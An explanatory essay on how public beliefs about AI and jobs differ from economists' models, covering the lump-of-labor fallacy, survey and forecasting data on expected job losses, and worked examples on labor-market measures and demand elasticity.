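# Public Beliefs and Economic Models of AI and Jobs: Where They Differ and Why It Matters Politically

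## What folk economics is and how economists think about jobs

Folk economics is the set of beliefs that people without training in economics hold about how the economy works, including where jobs come from, why prices rise, and who gains from trade. These beliefs differ from the usual economic models on how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work. Most people in surveys expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Economists have long treated such fears as a familiar mistake, though many are now unsure. This difference matters politically because governments answer to the public but take much of their advice from economists.

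In early 2025, for example, the software company Salesforce began using AI agents on its own help site. These agents, which it also sells, are programs that carry out tasks such as answering a customer's question without a person's involvement. By that September, AI handled half of the company's customer interactions, according to Fox Business' *Salesforce cuts 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO says*, and the chief executive, Marc Benioff, had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads."

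A support worker and an economist might read those numbers differently. The worker reasons that there used to be enough questions to keep 9,000 people busy, but the machine now handles half of them and 4,000 jobs have gone. Other firms will buy the same software, so the worker wonders where everybody will find work. The economist replies that the money Salesforce saves on support still exists. It goes to customers as lower prices, to shareholders, or to another department, and whoever receives it will spend it on things that somebody has to make. The economist concludes that in a few years about as many people will have jobs as before, many of them in different work, and that the country will be richer.

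Only weeks earlier, in July 2025, Benioff had argued much like the economist. In an interview with Kahn (2025), *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*, he predicted an explosion of small and medium-sized businesses. Salesforce had stopped hiring engineers, support agents and lawyers but was still hiring salespeople. Fortune (2025) called his later remark about heads a change of tune. That was partly right, because in July he had wondered aloud what AI other chief executives could be using for their big layoffs. But a cut in one department does not contradict a forecast about employment across the economy.

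It is less clear what happened to the 4,000. Salesforce says it moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business, left other vacancies unfilled, and added thousands of roles in sales and professional services. But hundreds is far fewer than 4,000, and Salesforce sells the software, so it has reason to present the outcome favorably. In June 2026 it announced another round of layoffs, and Sunil reported in *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (2026) that these reached the team behind the AI agents. Salesforce is also an extreme case, since it cut about 44% of its support staff. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders, only 21% had cut human agents because of AI, and those had cut 16.7% on average, as Gibson reported in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026).

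### Where the term comes from

Psychologists had long studied folk physics and folk biology, the common-sense ideas people have about moving objects or living things before they learn the science. In *Folk Economics* (2003), the economist Paul Rubin proposed an economic counterpart, the intuitive economics of untrained people. He credits Simon Newcomb, who had made the observation in an 1893 discussion of "popular political economy."

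In Rubin's account, folk economics covers how people divide wealth but not how they produce it. People who think this way believe that prices determine who gets how much but don't affect how much anyone makes or sells. Because labor is also traded, they assume the number of jobs is fixed too, so one person can get a job only if another loses one. Rubin compares economics to reading, which children have to be taught, rather than to speech, which they pick up unaided.

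The evidence for this was indirect, as Rubin conceded, and some of it was thin. For example, a large collection of psychologists' work on how people learn economics has no index entry for efficiency or productivity. Rubin acknowledged that this may reveal as much about the psychologists as about the public.

*Folk-economic beliefs* (2017), by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen, drops the assumption that the public is wrong. It defines folk-economic beliefs as the explicit, widespread beliefs about economic matters that people without systematic training hold, whether true or false. Correct beliefs need explaining as much as incorrect ones. In *How People Think about the Economy* (2021), Boyer complained that economists generally point out the error in a popular idea without asking why people find it convincing. Boyer and Petersen's definition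 suits the subject of AI better than Rubin's because nobody yet knows which popular beliefs about AI will turn out to be false.

Later work put the questions to large samples. Stefanie Stantcheva, an economist at Harvard, asks people open questions and sorts the answers by theme. *Perceptions, Mindsets and Beliefs Shaping Policy Views* (Stantcheva 2024) reports that when people were asked what they consider about the income tax, the most common theme in every political group was who pays and who benefits, while effects on the size of the economy hardly came up. This supports Rubin's claim about division and production, but less strongly than it seems to. Stantcheva also found that people who think a tax might harm the economy may still back it because they regard inequality as a serious problem. They see the effect on production but give it less weight.

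### Two beliefs that are easy to confuse

The lump-of-labor fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by a machine or a newcomer is lost to existing workers. Fortune (2026) traces the term to the English economist David Frederick Schloss, who in 1891 found the idea common among both workers and employers. Angry Bear's *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People*, a blog post by a long-standing critic of the charge, disputes that the people economists accuse of the fallacy really believe it.

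Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person's or group's gain tends to mean a loss for another. People can think this way about money, status or political power as well as jobs.

Rubin conflated the two, as do many teaching texts. One is the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), which pictures the fallacy as a pie of fixed size, where a bigger piece for one person means smaller pieces for the rest. A small example shows how the two differ.

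Lump-of-labor reasoning and zero-sum thinking are separate beliefs, and a person can hold either one without the other. In a village with two bakers who each work forty hours a week, a new oven halves the labor needed for each loaf. One villager assumes that the village will eat as much bread as before and that the bakers have no other work to do, so forty hours of work are permanently lost. This is lump-of-labor reasoning, but the villager may still see no conflict of interest, because each baker could work twenty hours for the same weekly pay and, leaving aside the price of the oven, nobody would be worse off. A second villager expects cheaper bread to sell in the next valley and the bakery to hire a third baker, so the amount of work grows. But this villager also believes that whatever the oven's owner earns must come out of the bakers' wages, which is zero-sum thinking without the lump-of-labor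 assumption.

A third villager thinks that bread will get cheaper and the village as a whole will gain, but that the older baker will lose the job and never find one as good. This view differs from both of the earlier beliefs. Standard economics allows for losers in any technical change, provided the winners gain more than the losers lose. So saying that AI will hurt some people is not in itself a mistake of either kind.

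### Measures that can move in opposite directions

People often answer a question about one economic quantity with a fact about another. Seven quantities come up repeatedly in arguments over AI and jobs.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Jobs in one firm | People on one employer's payroll |
| Jobs in one occupation | Everyone who does one kind of work, for whatever employer |
| Total employment | Everyone in the economy who has a job |
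| Unemployment rate | People without a job who are looking for one, as a share of the labor force (the job seekers plus everyone who has a job) |
| Labor force participation rate | The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one |
| Wages | What an hour or a year of work pays; real wages allow for rising prices |
| Labor share | The fraction of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital |

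The support worker at Salesforce was right about the firm, but the firm's 44% cut would have been a poor guide to the occupation as a whole. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall since at least 2009. The decline is uneven. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still growing according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Economists have misjudged the occupation too. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is quoted arguing that AI was fueling the industry's expansion, which is hard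 to reconcile with Revelio's worldwide figures.

The number of jobs in a country and its unemployment rate can also fall at the same time. In November 2026 the United States lost 6,000 jobs, and its unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that the rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. A person who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Suppose that 57 of 100 adults have jobs and 3 are looking, which makes the unemployment rate 3 in 60, or 5%. If two of the three stop looking, the rate drops to 1 in 58, or 1.7%, even though nobody has found a job.

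Two of the rates together give the number most people have in mind, the share of adults who actually work:

share of adults with a job = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

With the November participation rate of 61.8%, from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), the employment-to-population ratio comes to 61.8% × 0.96, or 59.3%. If AI discouraged people from looking for work, the participation rate would fall, and somebody who watched only unemployment would miss it. The November figures are not evidence that this has happened. A labor force can also shrink because people retire or fewer immigrants arrive, and Rainey describes AI as a source of investment that helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs.

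Professional economists drew opposite conclusions from this jobs report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" and dismissed the fall in payrolls, arguing that most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and pointed to how little hiring there was. She also stressed pay. Hourly wages had risen 3% in a year while prices had risen 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than before.

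The labor share can fall even while real wages rise. Suppose an economy's income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. New machines raise income to 150, the same people keep their jobs, prices do not change, and workers now receive 75. Their pay has risen by a quarter, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 50%, and owners have received 35 of the 50 that the machines added. In a heated conversation, the prediction that machines will make workers poorer can sound like the prediction that most of the gain will go to owners, but only the second is correct in this example.

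### Following one market or all of them

Economists have two ways to trace a change like the one at Salesforce. Partial equilibrium analysis examines a single market and assumes everything outside it stays the same. Suppose a support desk has 100 agents who answer 10,000 questions a week, and software takes over half the questions. If the volume stays the same, the desk needs only 50 agents. But each answer now costs less, so the firm may offer help around the clock or include it with its cheapest plan, and the volume may double to 20,000. Software then answers 10,000 questions, and the other 10,000 keep all 100 agents busy. So even within one market, the share of work done by software does not determine how many jobs are lost.

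General equilibrium analysis includes the effects of a change in one market on all the others. If the number of questions stays at 10,000 and 50 agents leave, the firm's savings go to its customers, shareholders or remaining staff. Some of them eat out more often, so restaurants hire, and some invest in businesses that build things. The 50 former agents spend less while they are out of work, which reduces hiring elsewhere. Their search for jobs also holds down pay in similar occupations, which makes hiring there cheaper. Economists count jobs again only after prices and wages have adjusted so that supply equals demand in every market.

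The St. Louis Fed says other industries will grow as one declines because human wants are infinite. That is a reason to expect endless demand for goods and services, but not for workers unless meeting those wants continues to take people. It also doesn't tell us how long a 50-year-old support agent will need to find a new trade, or what that trade will pay. The worker in the opening case went wrong, if at all, by taking a result from one market and multiplying it by the number of firms. Economists are similarly tempted to answer a person's question about next year's rent with reassurance about total employment.

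Economists also use more than one model. In the simplest textbook version, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one, so a new technology changes pay and the mix of occupations but has no lasting effect on the number of jobs. Other models allow for the time it takes workers to find jobs and employers to fill vacancies. Some divide each job into tasks. Machines take over some of these tasks and new ones appear for people, but the new tasks may not make up for the lost ones. In other models, machines can eventually do everything a person can, and in some of these the wage falls toward the cost of having a machine do the same work. An economist who reasons from the textbook version will think the support worker is confused, but one who reasons from the last kind of model may not.

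There are three possible explanations for the disagreement, and they lead to different predictions. The first is that the public is mistaken, because people assume the amount of work is fixed or project one firm's layoffs onto a whole country. If so, job losses at firms that adopt AI should leave total employment roughly unchanged, and people should worry less once they learn how the savings are spent elsewhere in the economy. The second is that economic models omit something workers have good reason to fear, such as the years between one job and the next, or AI that can do almost any work. If so, people who lose their jobs should suffer large and lasting losses even where total employment recovers. The third is that the two sides disagree about who gains. They might accept the same forecast for output, and even for jobs, but one side doesn't expect to receive any of the money. In that case,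 teaching people economics should change few minds, and views of AI should depend more on what people own and whom they trust. All three explanations can be true at once. For example, a support worker may be wrong about total employment but right about what the next job will pay and who will keep the savings.

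## What the public and economists each expect AI to do to jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, and few economists predict an increase. Most economists say they are uncertain when polled about unemployment, but when asked for numbers, the typical economist expects the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 to be lower than officially projected. The two groups therefore differ less over the direction of change than over how sure they are of it, and they differ most over what governments should do.

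### What the public expects

From February to June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in the median country 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% not much difference and 9% more jobs, while 25% were not sure.

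People who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more in 34 of the 37 countries, and pessimism was more common in rich countries. South Korea and Australia had the highest share expecting fewer jobs, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more. Many people in poorer countries didn't know what to expect, so less pessimism there doesn't necessarily mean more optimism. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, and TechSpot attributes much of that difference to uncertainty among everyone else. This pattern counts against the idea that the fear comes from a lack of schooling, although most educated people have never studied economics. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also reports pessimism about AI's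 effect on inequality.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 U.S. adults conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. In it, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference, and 14% were not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and was lowest among people over 65, at 63%.

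Pew asked about total employment, but some people may have answered an easier question, whether AI will take jobs from people. Even McClain and Park move between the two, introducing the figures by writing that more Americans think AI "will take people's jobs." Almost any economist would agree that AI will take some jobs. The disagreement is over whether enough new ones will appear. A poll by the British firm YouGov in nine Western countries mentioned both job losses and job creation. Majorities in most of the nine still thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. People are less pessimistic about their own prospects than about the country's. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 32% of American workers expected AI to leave fewer job opportunities for them personally.

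On balance, Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. In October 2026 the polling company CivicScience and the news site Axios surveyed more than 7,300 American adults online for a new index of opinion on AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the net scores, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. The idea that AI will lead to faster economic growth scored +10, and the idea that it will create more jobs scored −30.4.

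Berkowitz describes this as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to them individually. But the number of jobs in a country is just as collective as its growth rate. A simpler reading is that people expect output to grow faster than the need for workers, and the two can go together:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

If AI raises output by 10% and output per worker by 15%, employment falls by a little over 4%. Whether this would happen is an empirical question, but the logic is sound. The −30.4 figure also somewhat overstates the fear of job losses, because someone who expects AI to leave the number of jobs unchanged, as in the simplest textbook model, should also reject the claim that it will create more.

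The wording of a survey question can greatly change people's answers about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys about AI in general, all with random samples. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The positive share was almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll, but the negative share was nearly the same. The questions differ in other ways, since one is about feelings and the other about effects, but Roser found more negative views than positive ones in all five surveys.

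Offering a middle answer softens the result much less when the question is about jobs. Only a tenth of Americans chose Pew's middle answer, that AI will not make much difference, which is also the answer closest to what economists have traditionally taught.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the public and AI experts both largely thought the jobs of cashiers, journalists and factory workers were at risk, but disagreed widely about truck drivers. The public was far more concerned about job loss than the experts were, according to *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*, a news report on the comparison. The experts specialized in AI, not labor markets. They may know better than most people how software could change a trucker's tasks, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict where truckers will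 work next.

### What economists expect

In May 2026, the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of prominent American economists whether the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries. Almost two thirds were uncertain, 25% disagreed and 9% agreed, according to the center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*. These shares are weighted by how confident each economist was in their answer. Eric Maskin of Harvard thought that many jobs would surely disappear but that nobody yet knew how many new ones would appear. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley noted that past innovations had not raised unemployment, but "this time could be different."

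More of the same economists took a position on pay. About half (51%) agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and only 13% disagreed. Daron Acemoglu of MIT was uncertain because he saw little evidence of such harm outside coding and thought displaced high-skilled workers might take jobs from low-skilled ones. On a third question, 69% agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially less certain.

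Pew's 71% and the Clark Center's 9% are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked about the number of jobs over twenty years, while the Clark Center asked whether unemployment would rise substantially over ten. An economist who expects unemployment to go from 4% to 4.5% would disagree with the Clark Center's statement but could still tell Pew that there will be fewer jobs. An economist who expects millions of people to stop looking for work could also give both answers, because the unemployment rate doesn't count people who aren't looking.

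Economists' answers are closer to the public's when the question also counts small effects. In July 2026 the research arm of the job site Indeed surveyed up to 120 economists and labor market experts at universities, financial firms and research organizations. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment over the next year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. The experts differed most from the public in how many expected a gain. Only 5% of Americans told Pew that AI would mean more jobs, though Pew asked about a much longer period.

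The panel was also more worried about graduates than about other workers. Over the next year, 57% expected AI to push down the wages of people with degrees, while 34% expected this for people without degrees. Most (61%) had become more concerned over the past year that AI could displace graduates. But the panelists disagreed about which occupations would lose jobs, and software development came near the top of both the list of occupations they expected to lose the most jobs to AI and the list they expected to gain the most.

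Forecasts from such panels deserve some caution even over a few months, let alone to 2050. On average, the Indeed panel expected unemployment to rise to about 4.4% by the end of 2026. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that it was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Economists had also expected employers to add more than 90,000 jobs that month, but payrolls fell. The low unemployment rate doesn't show that the pessimists on the panel were wrong about AI, because the labor force had shrunk.

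On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now." *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reproduces its three points. The signers think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks they see include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include big gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions now to steer AI toward complementing people.

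The statement doesn't forecast employment, so an economist could sign it and still answer "uncertain" to the Clark Center. It matters more for who signed it. Acemoglu, who has long been skeptical of big claims about AI and productivity, is among the signatories, and Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made him more worried about disruption in the near term. Unlike a poll, the statement doesn't show how widely economists share its view, because nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign. Still, 16 Nobel laureates treat mass displacement as a risk worth preparing for, which makes it hard to keep dismissing the fear of it as a beginner's mistake.

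### A study that asked both groups for numbers

None of these polls put the same question to economists and to the public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did, and they asked for figures instead of agreement or disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts for the US economy from five groups:

- 69 economists, most of whom study AI, growth or technological change
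- 27 employees of AI companies
- 25 researchers who work on AI policy
- 38 "superforecasters," people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments
- 401 members of the general public

The experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, but only about 3% of those invited finished the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the organization that ran the study, calls the 69 participants "leading economists." That is generous, since only two of them came from the study's list of well-known economists, though over a third had published in one of the top five economics journals. The participants were also younger and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this.

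Each person first gave odds for three scenarios of how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can write a literature review like a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all the programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including everything that freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerks do, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely firms use AI.

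The economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The public sample gave them 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%, respectively. The public sample thus gave the rapid scenario, the most extreme of the three, slightly better odds, and did not expect less of AI than the economists did.

Participants then forecast the economy twice, once based on everything they believed and once assuming a particular scenario had come true. The main measure for jobs was the labor force participation rate, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast and combines the two kinds of AI expert into one group.

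| Group | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Yearly economic growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

The public expects slightly higher participation than the economists do at every date, and under rapid progress it also expects faster growth. The economists are more pessimistic than the Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official projections for Congress and expects participation of about 62% in the late 2040s. The median economist's figure is 58.3%, almost four points lower, even without assuming rapid progress.

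Part of that decline is due to the aging population. To estimate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 under slow AI progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people in an adult population of 270 million, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. They acknowledge that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too, so the figure is only rough.

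The economists expected little of this to show up as unemployment. Even under rapid progress, they forecast an unemployment rate of only about 6%. With labor force participation at 55%, that would leave just under 52% of adults in work (55% × 0.94), compared with about 59% in November 2026. An answer to the Clark Center's question about unemployment would not reflect most of that fall.

Participants were also much less certain than the medians suggest. They each gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. For labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' typical range ran from 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The top of that range would be a mild continuation of present trends, while the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had left the labor force, which would be unlike anything in the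 country's modern history.

The economists who expect AI to improve greatly but the economy to change little in the ordinary case most often cited slow and uneven adoption in their written explanations. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The economists also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of chips and electric power. An economist who reasons this way may agree with a worried programmer about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how soon employers will reorganize around it.

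The two groups also disagreed about where people will work. The economists expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labor force in 2025 to 57% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The public expected them to shrink to 42%, and was the only group to forecast a decline. The economist's reassurance to a laid-off support agent depends on jobs opening up elsewhere, but most of the public sample did not expect that to happen in the sector where economists see the most room for new jobs.

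By November 2026, participation had already fallen to 61.8%, below what the median member of the public expected for 2030 and halfway to the economists' figure. Retirement and lower immigration may explain most of the drop. The forecasts also predate "We Must Act Now" and the survey in which most of the Indeed panel reported growing more worried about graduates, so economists might give gloomier numbers in a new round.

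### Why the public's forecasts look milder than its poll answers

In Pew's survey, 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs, yet the public's median forecast in the forecasting study is that participation will fall by barely half a point by 2030. Part of the explanation is that the poll counts how many people expect a fall, while the forecast measures how large a fall they expect. If 71% of people expected a half-point drop in participation and the rest expected no change, the median forecast would be a half-point drop. Pew's question also covered the next 20 years, so the public's forecast for 2050 is a fairer comparison than the one for 2030. The median forecast for 2050 is 2.6 points below the 2025 level.

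Participation is also a poor measure of the job loss people fear. A support agent who loses a job to AI and spends the next two years applying for work is still in the labor force. A respondent who imagined millions of people in that position could put participation at 62% without contradiction.

The share of adults in the labor force is also different from the number of jobs. At a participation rate of 62%, about 167 million of today's 270 million American adults are in the labor force. If the adult population grows by 5% by 2050, the public's forecast of 60.0% would mean about 170 million people working or looking for work, and the economists' 58.3% would mean about 165 million. Taken literally, and under that population assumption, only the economists' forecast implies a smaller workforce than today's. Few members of the public probably did this calculation before answering.

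Karger and colleagues gave participants background information and historical data with each question, whereas Pew's respondents had no such starting point. The participation rate moves slowly, so a person who has just looked at decades of it, and at a current value of 62.6%, will probably pick a number nearby and feel reckless picking 40%. Showing the data could equally be considered a flaw, because it may have pulled people away from what they really believed, or an improvement, because people thought harder once they had the facts. The choice between these interpretations affects whether we should conclude that the public is wrong. If seeing a chart is enough to make people's forecasts moderate, part of the gloom in polls may be a quick reaction to a vague question rather than a settled belief.

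The public sample was also unusual, because it came from CloudResearch Connect, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Participants received a flat $30, later raised to $40, and people willing to answer a long set of economic forecasting questions for that money are probably more comfortable with numbers than most. Roser excludes polls of people who sign themselves up and shows how wrong they can be. On one question about young Americans, such a poll found 20% agreement, while Pew's random sample found 3%. The participation medians also come from only 226 of the 401 people, perhaps partly because the researchers dropped some contradictory forecasts that participants had not corrected. The study is therefore weak evidence that Americans in general are more optimistic than economists, but better evidence that people can worry about AI and jobs without expecting a catastrophe.

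### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. By contrast, Tom Cunningham, an economist they cite, argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. The study also found larger differences within groups, such as economists or the public, than between them. Two economists picked at random would probably disagree more than the median economist and the median member of the public do.

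The public sample seems to have expected about as much AI progress as the experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts on average put the odds of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 62%, economists at 61% and the public at 59%.

The public and the economists disagree most about policy. Karger and colleagues asked about six measures, including retraining for workers in jobs at high risk of automation, a tax on computing power, a guaranteed job for everyone who wants one, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 57.1% of the public supported a job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists, and 47.9% supported a basic income, compared with 37.4% of the economists. The economists much preferred retraining, which 71.8% supported, though they gave it only a 10% chance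 of becoming policy.

The gap on basic income could be due to chance. Only 69 economists took part, so a figure like 37.4% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is as large as the gap itself. The economists were also almost evenly split, with 38.2% opposed, even though they expected a basic income to lower participation by two percentage points. The gap on the job guarantee is 43 points, which is too large to be explained by chance, and 56.8% of the economists opposed the policy.

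Different forecasts cannot explain the 43-point gap, because the public expected slightly more people to be in the labor force than the economists did. A voter may want a job guarantee even if they think large job losses are unlikely, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. An economist may be just as worried about job losses but think a guarantee would cost too much or wouldn't work.

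## The case that the public is making an economic error

Economists who think the public is wrong about AI and jobs accept that machines put people out of work. They argue that the public overlooks the jobs created afterwards. When software replaces the staff of a support desk, the losses are easy to see. The savings pay for new jobs later, in other firms and often in other towns, and the people who get them have no reason to connect them with the software.

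In *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy*, the economist Bryan Caplan recalls that he too worried about machines until he read Frédéric Bastiat, a French writer of the 1840s. Bastiat accused his opponents of "Sisyphism," after the figure in Greek legend who must roll the same boulder up the same hill forever, and so always has work but never produces anything. Bastiat and Caplan regard work as what people must do to get the things they want, so they count it as a gain when a machine reduces the work needed. Caplan adds that if machines used up jobs, nobody would have one by now, because two hundred years ago everyone farmed and today one farmer can feed a hundred people.

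### How the charge reached the textbooks

David Schloss named the lump-of-labor fallacy in 1891 when explaining why workers disliked piece-work, which pays by the item instead of by the hour. He wrote that they believed in "a certain fixed amount of work to be done." They thought a fast worker was taking someone else's share, and that the decent thing was to work slowly and leave work for others. Schloss supported the campaign for an eight-hour day and did not accuse its supporters of this fallacy.

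Others did, as Tom Walker's *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* recounts. In 1894 John Rae, another supporter of the eight-hour day, argued without using Schloss's phrase that shorter hours would not cure unemployment. He expected rested workers to produce as much in eight hours as they had in a longer day, so employers would not need extra workers. Employers' associations and newspapers took up his conclusion in the early 1900s. Bye's *Principles of Economics*, a textbook used from the 1920s into the 1940s, taught students to refute the fallacy, and Paul Samuelson's *Economics* taught later generations the same. Economists now also say that fears about immigrants and machines rest on the fallacy. A 2017 paper by Tito Boeri and co-authors, quoted by Angry Bear, opens by calling economists "active militants" against the idea.

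### Where the savings go

The economist's answer to the Salesforce worker was that whoever receives the savings will spend them. Who receives them depends largely on competition. If a firm's rivals can buy the same software, the firm has to lower its prices, and its customers have more to spend. If it has no serious rivals, its owners and remaining staff keep the money.

Some of them will save it instead. Banks and stock markets channel those savings to firms that want to build something, and the firms pay construction crews and machine makers. Making the software takes labor too, but those jobs can't replace the lost ones on their own, because nobody would buy a machine that took as much labor to build and run as it saved.

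New products take longer to arrive. A household with all the bread and shirts it wants will not buy many more when they get cheaper, but it may buy a car or a video game once someone has invented them. Caplan also points out that workers in technologically advanced countries earn far more than workers elsewhere, which would be odd if technology reduced the demand for them. Rich countries also have more schooling and steadier governments, so the comparison is weaker than it looks, but it still counts against the idea that machines make labor worthless.

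### One industry, and then all the others

Whether an industry gains or loses jobs when it becomes more productive depends on how much more its customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call the elasticity e, and let A be the factor by which output per worker grows, so that A is 1.25 for a 25% gain. Assume that wages stay the same, that labor is the only cost, and that firms pass on the whole saving to customers. Then:

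1. Each item takes 1/A as much labor as before, so its price falls to 1/A of the old price.
2. Customers respond by buying A^e times as much.
3. The industry needs A^e × 1/A, or A^(e−1), times as many workers.

In an industry with 1,000 workers who earn $50,000 each and annual sales of $50 million, a 25% productivity gain lowers the price by 20% if firms pass on all the savings. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy only about 12% more, and the industry needs 894 workers. If it is 2, they buy 56% more, and the industry needs 1,250. At an elasticity of 1, the number of jobs does not change. If firms pass on none of the savings, prices and sales stay the same, and employment falls to 800.

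Demand for food is the standard example of low elasticity, because people who can already afford enough food don't eat twice as much when the price halves. Farming therefore shed workers as it became more productive. In a young industry whose product most people cannot yet afford, a price cut can bring in so many new customers that employment grows. Caplan similarly writes that employment often grows fastest where technology advances fastest.

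A change in one industry's employment doesn't determine what happens to the country's total. In the case where 106 people lose their jobs, sales fall from $50 million to $44.7 million, which leaves customers with $5.3 million to spend on other things. If other industries also pay $50,000 a worker and have no costs except labor, that money pays for 106 jobs. Customers of the industry that grows spend $12.5 million more on its product and $12.5 million less elsewhere, so other industries lose 250 jobs. In this simple economy, the elasticity affects which industries people work in but not the total number of jobs.

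The result depends on two assumptions: that total spending does not fall, and that a dollar spent elsewhere employs as many people as it did before. Suppose the industries that receive the $5.3 million pay out only 60% of their sales in wages. The money then pays for about 63 jobs, leaving about 42 people still looking for work. In the textbook account, either they accept lower pay or the central bank cuts interest rates until spending rises enough to employ them. Economists who accuse the public of error rely on these adjustments as much as on the customers' spare cash.

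### Tests that have nothing to do with AI

If a country had a fixed amount of work to share out, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 39 would create 2.6% more jobs. France made this cut in 1982. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours with people who already worked slightly less, and found that the 40-hour workers became more likely to lose their jobs. But the government had also protected the monthly pay of minimum-wage workers, which raised the hourly cost of their labor and could have destroyed jobs by itself. Hourly pay also rose in Germany, where unions won shorter weeks from 1985 and workers were compensated for the lost time. Jennifer Hunt found no sign that the German cuts had created jobs. Both results contradict the prediction based on a fixed amount of work, but neither shows what shorter hours would do if hourly pay stayed the same.

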